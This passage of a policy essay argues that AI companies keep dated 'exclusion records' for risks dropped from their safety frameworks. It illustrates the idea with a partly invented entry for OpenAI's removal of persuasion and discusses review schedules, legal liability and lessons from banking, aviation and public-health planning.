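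OpenAI explains some of its decisions well. It says, for instance, that the accounts of how self-copying AI could cause harm are not yet mature enough. But it doesn't name an individual owner or a next review date for any category.

The larger gap concerns everything outside the five second-tier risks, which OpenAI calls Research Categories. Gradual disempowerment is in neither tier, and no entry shows whether anyone at OpenAI considered it. Persuasion gets a paragraph in a box about changes from the previous version, which says OpenAI will continue to study persuasive capabilities. But OpenAI promises periodic reports to the Safety Advisory Group only on the Research Categories, so persuasion, which was on the main list for over a year, lacks the route back to it that second-tier risks have.

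### What an exclusion record should contain

A workable record needs seven fields. Most of them would have helped in a case where a known concern disappeared.

- The item, in the words of whoever raised it. When the London clinic group narrowed its concern about patients' understanding, the original wording would have shown what was lost.
- The rule that excluded it. If a company names a single criterion, critics know what sort of evidence could change its mind.
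- The evidence available at the time. Later readers can then judge the decision without relying on what they have since learned.
- An owner. This should be one person with the authority to reopen the item, because at Babcock & Wilcox the engineers who understood the danger had no control over operators' instructions.
- A review date. The clinic group meant to return to patients' understanding and never did.
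- A trigger for reopening the item before that date.
- The outcome, which the owner fills in after each review or after any harm.

Anyone, including people outside the company, should be able to propose an entry. Assessors should not be able to rewrite the first field, but they can add their own interpretation beside it. Vaguely worded concerns, which often include early warnings, will then stay in the record until someone can make them more precise.

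The hypothetical entry below covers persuasion as of 15 April 2025, when OpenAI removed it from its tracked risks. OpenAI published no such entry, and the last column shows which parts are real.

| Field | Illustrative entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | OpenAI's 2023 framework |
| Rule | Not measurable: no test before release can show how a model would affect a whole population | Invented, since OpenAI named no single criterion |
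| Evidence | OpenAI's four levels of persuasion; its "Medium" rating for its o1 model in 2024; a study in which chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories | Real |
| Owner | The head of the team that investigates influence operations | Invented |
| Review date | 15 October 2025 | Invented |
| Trigger | Another large developer begins testing models for manipulation, or a controlled study finds that a model changes political opinions more than professional campaigners do | Invented |
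| Outcome | Excluded on 15 April 2025, with no review yet | Real date |

The first part of the trigger would have been met within about five months, because Google DeepMind announced its manipulation threshold and tests in September 2025. This trigger was written with hindsight, but it follows from the reason for the exclusion. If OpenAI had dropped persuasion because nobody could measure it, the natural thing to check later would have been whether anyone had learned how.

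Reopening the entry wouldn't have obliged OpenAI to track persuasion again. It might have looked at Google's tests and decided that a change of opinion in a study is too little evidence about an election. Outside researchers could have checked that claim because it would have been about a specific test. If OpenAI had really excluded persuasion because of the size of the harm, the entry would have needed a trigger based on that size.

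### What the outcomes could show

After some years, the last field would provide the missing denominator, the total number of dropped concerns. It could also show which exclusion rules work badly.

| Reason for exclusion | Entries | Later caused serious harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to measure | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Below the severity cut-off | 60 | 1 | 1.7% |

With results like these, the company should keep its cut-off and reconsider how it treats risks that are hard to measure. If it had not recorded a reason for each exclusion, it would know only that seven entries in 100 had gone wrong.

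Even if none of the 100 entries had caused harm, the company could not conclude that its exclusions were safe, because the sample is small. Similarly, British planners could not rule out a coronavirus pandemic just because the previous century had none. Companies that pooled their records would learn faster, provided they used similar rules.

### Evidence that such records change decisions

There is little evidence on whether recording omissions helps, and there appears to be none for AI. The defence procedure, the banking rules and the NIST guidance all give sensible reasons for doing it, but none reports a comparison between organisations that do and those that don't.

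The strongest case for keeping such a record comes from banking. PwC's *Risks not in VaR (RNIV) and their role in market risk management*, a consultancy report that favours the framework, says that these risks account for a material share of the capital that participating banks hold under their own models. So the lists clearly affect how much capital banks set aside. But the regulator requires banks to hold this capital, and holding it doesn't show that traders take fewer hidden risks or that banks suffer fewer surprises.

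NHS England says its standards have been instrumental in identifying and reducing risks to patients. That may well be true, but NHS England gives no figures, and the focus groups' complaints about enforcement suggest that some organisations don't follow the standards properly.

The Nimrod case is evidence against relying on a log, though it is a single case, and investigators examined it because an aircraft had crashed. It shows that recording something in a log does not ensure that anyone will act on it.

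A company could test the idea fairly cheaply by giving every excluded concern an entry, then choosing half of them at random to receive an owner, a review date and a trigger. After two years, it could count how many concerns staff had reopened in each half. It could also ask outside experts whether reopening each one had been worthwhile, without telling them which half it came from. Serious harm would probably be too rare to compare between the halves, but the company would learn whether the extra fields led staff to revisit excluded concerns.

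### Lists that nobody reads

The most practical objection is that if nobody deletes anything from the record, it will grow until people stop reading it. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that too much material can overload a hazard log and obscure the hazards. Haddon-Cave similarly wanted safety cases to be succinct, proportionate and "document-lite", according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

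Limiting entries to concerns that an informed reader might expect would remove most of the clutter. Reviewing older entries less often can save much of the remaining work. Suppose a company adds 100 entries a year and spends 15 minutes on each review. If it reviews every entry every year, it will have 1,500 reviews to do in the fifteenth year, which would take 375 hours. If it instead doubles the interval after each uneventful review, it will review an entry 1, 3, 7 and 15 years after adding it. The fifteenth year then has only 400 reviews, which would take 100 hours.

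Longer intervals would be dangerous as the only safeguard, since AI can change a great deal in four years. The triggers are there to catch those changes, so the company would still need to check new incidents and research against them. This would suit a language model, which could read all 1,500 triggers every week and pass possible matches to the owners. Senior managers would need to see only the entries that somebody proposed to reopen.

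### Written exclusions as evidence in court

A company's lawyers may object to such a record more strongly than its engineers do. If a company writes that it considered teenagers' dependence on its chatbot and decided not to test for it, a bereaved family's lawyer can use the entry as evidence that the company knew about the danger. This worry is realistic, since plaintiffs in the lawsuits over GPT-4o allege that OpenAI ignored internal warnings.

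The usual reply is that the evidence will exist anyway. Staff discuss their concerns in messages and memos, as the engineers at Babcock & Wilcox did, and a court may be able to obtain those documents. A dated entry that gives a good reason for excluding a risk could help the company by showing that someone had considered it carefully with the evidence then available. The Ministry of Defence tells staff to keep its hazard logs accurate, attributable and complete because the logs could come up in legal proceedings.

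This reply works for companies with good reasons. A company with a bad reason, such as wanting to release its model before a competitor, would be safer in court with nothing in writing. Lawyers can't always tell in advance which reasons will look bad, so they may advise everyone to be vague. A vague entry such as "does not meet criteria" would be of little use to a plaintiff or to a safety team.

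Sharing the full record with a regulator and publishing a summary would reduce the problem. Banks will have to make their inventories available to their regulator, and AI companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice already give the AI Office more detail than they publish. Legislators could also stop courts from treating an entry in an exclusion record as proof of negligence by itself, while leaving families free to sue over the harm. American aviation has a similar protection. Pilots can report safety problems confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish them, except where they concern accidents or crimes. Without some protection of this kind, companies with more to hide would probably keep less complete records.

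### Recording a concern instead of acting on it

Recording a problem can also make people feel they have dealt with it. For more than a decade, British risk assessments referred to a national plan for SARS that the Covid-19 Inquiry could not find. Mentioning the plan may have done more harm than leaving it out, since an official who saw no plan listed might have asked whether one existed.

A record is least useful when the problem is easy to fix. At Babcock & Wilcox, assigning the engineers' concern an owner and a review date six months away would have been a poor substitute for sending customers clearer instructions. Before opening an entry, staff should therefore ask whether they could fix the problem with about as much effort as recording it would take.

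For more expensive remedies, the best protection is a consequence that takes effect unless someone acts. Banks, for example, pay for a risk missing from their models until they add it. An AI company could decide that if an owner missed a review date, the excluded item would automatically become a Research Category, which brings a duty to study it. The owner could avoid this by carrying out the review and explaining why the exclusion should stand. Some owners would write the same explanation every year, but an outside evaluator with access to the record could find these by comparing each year's entries with the last.
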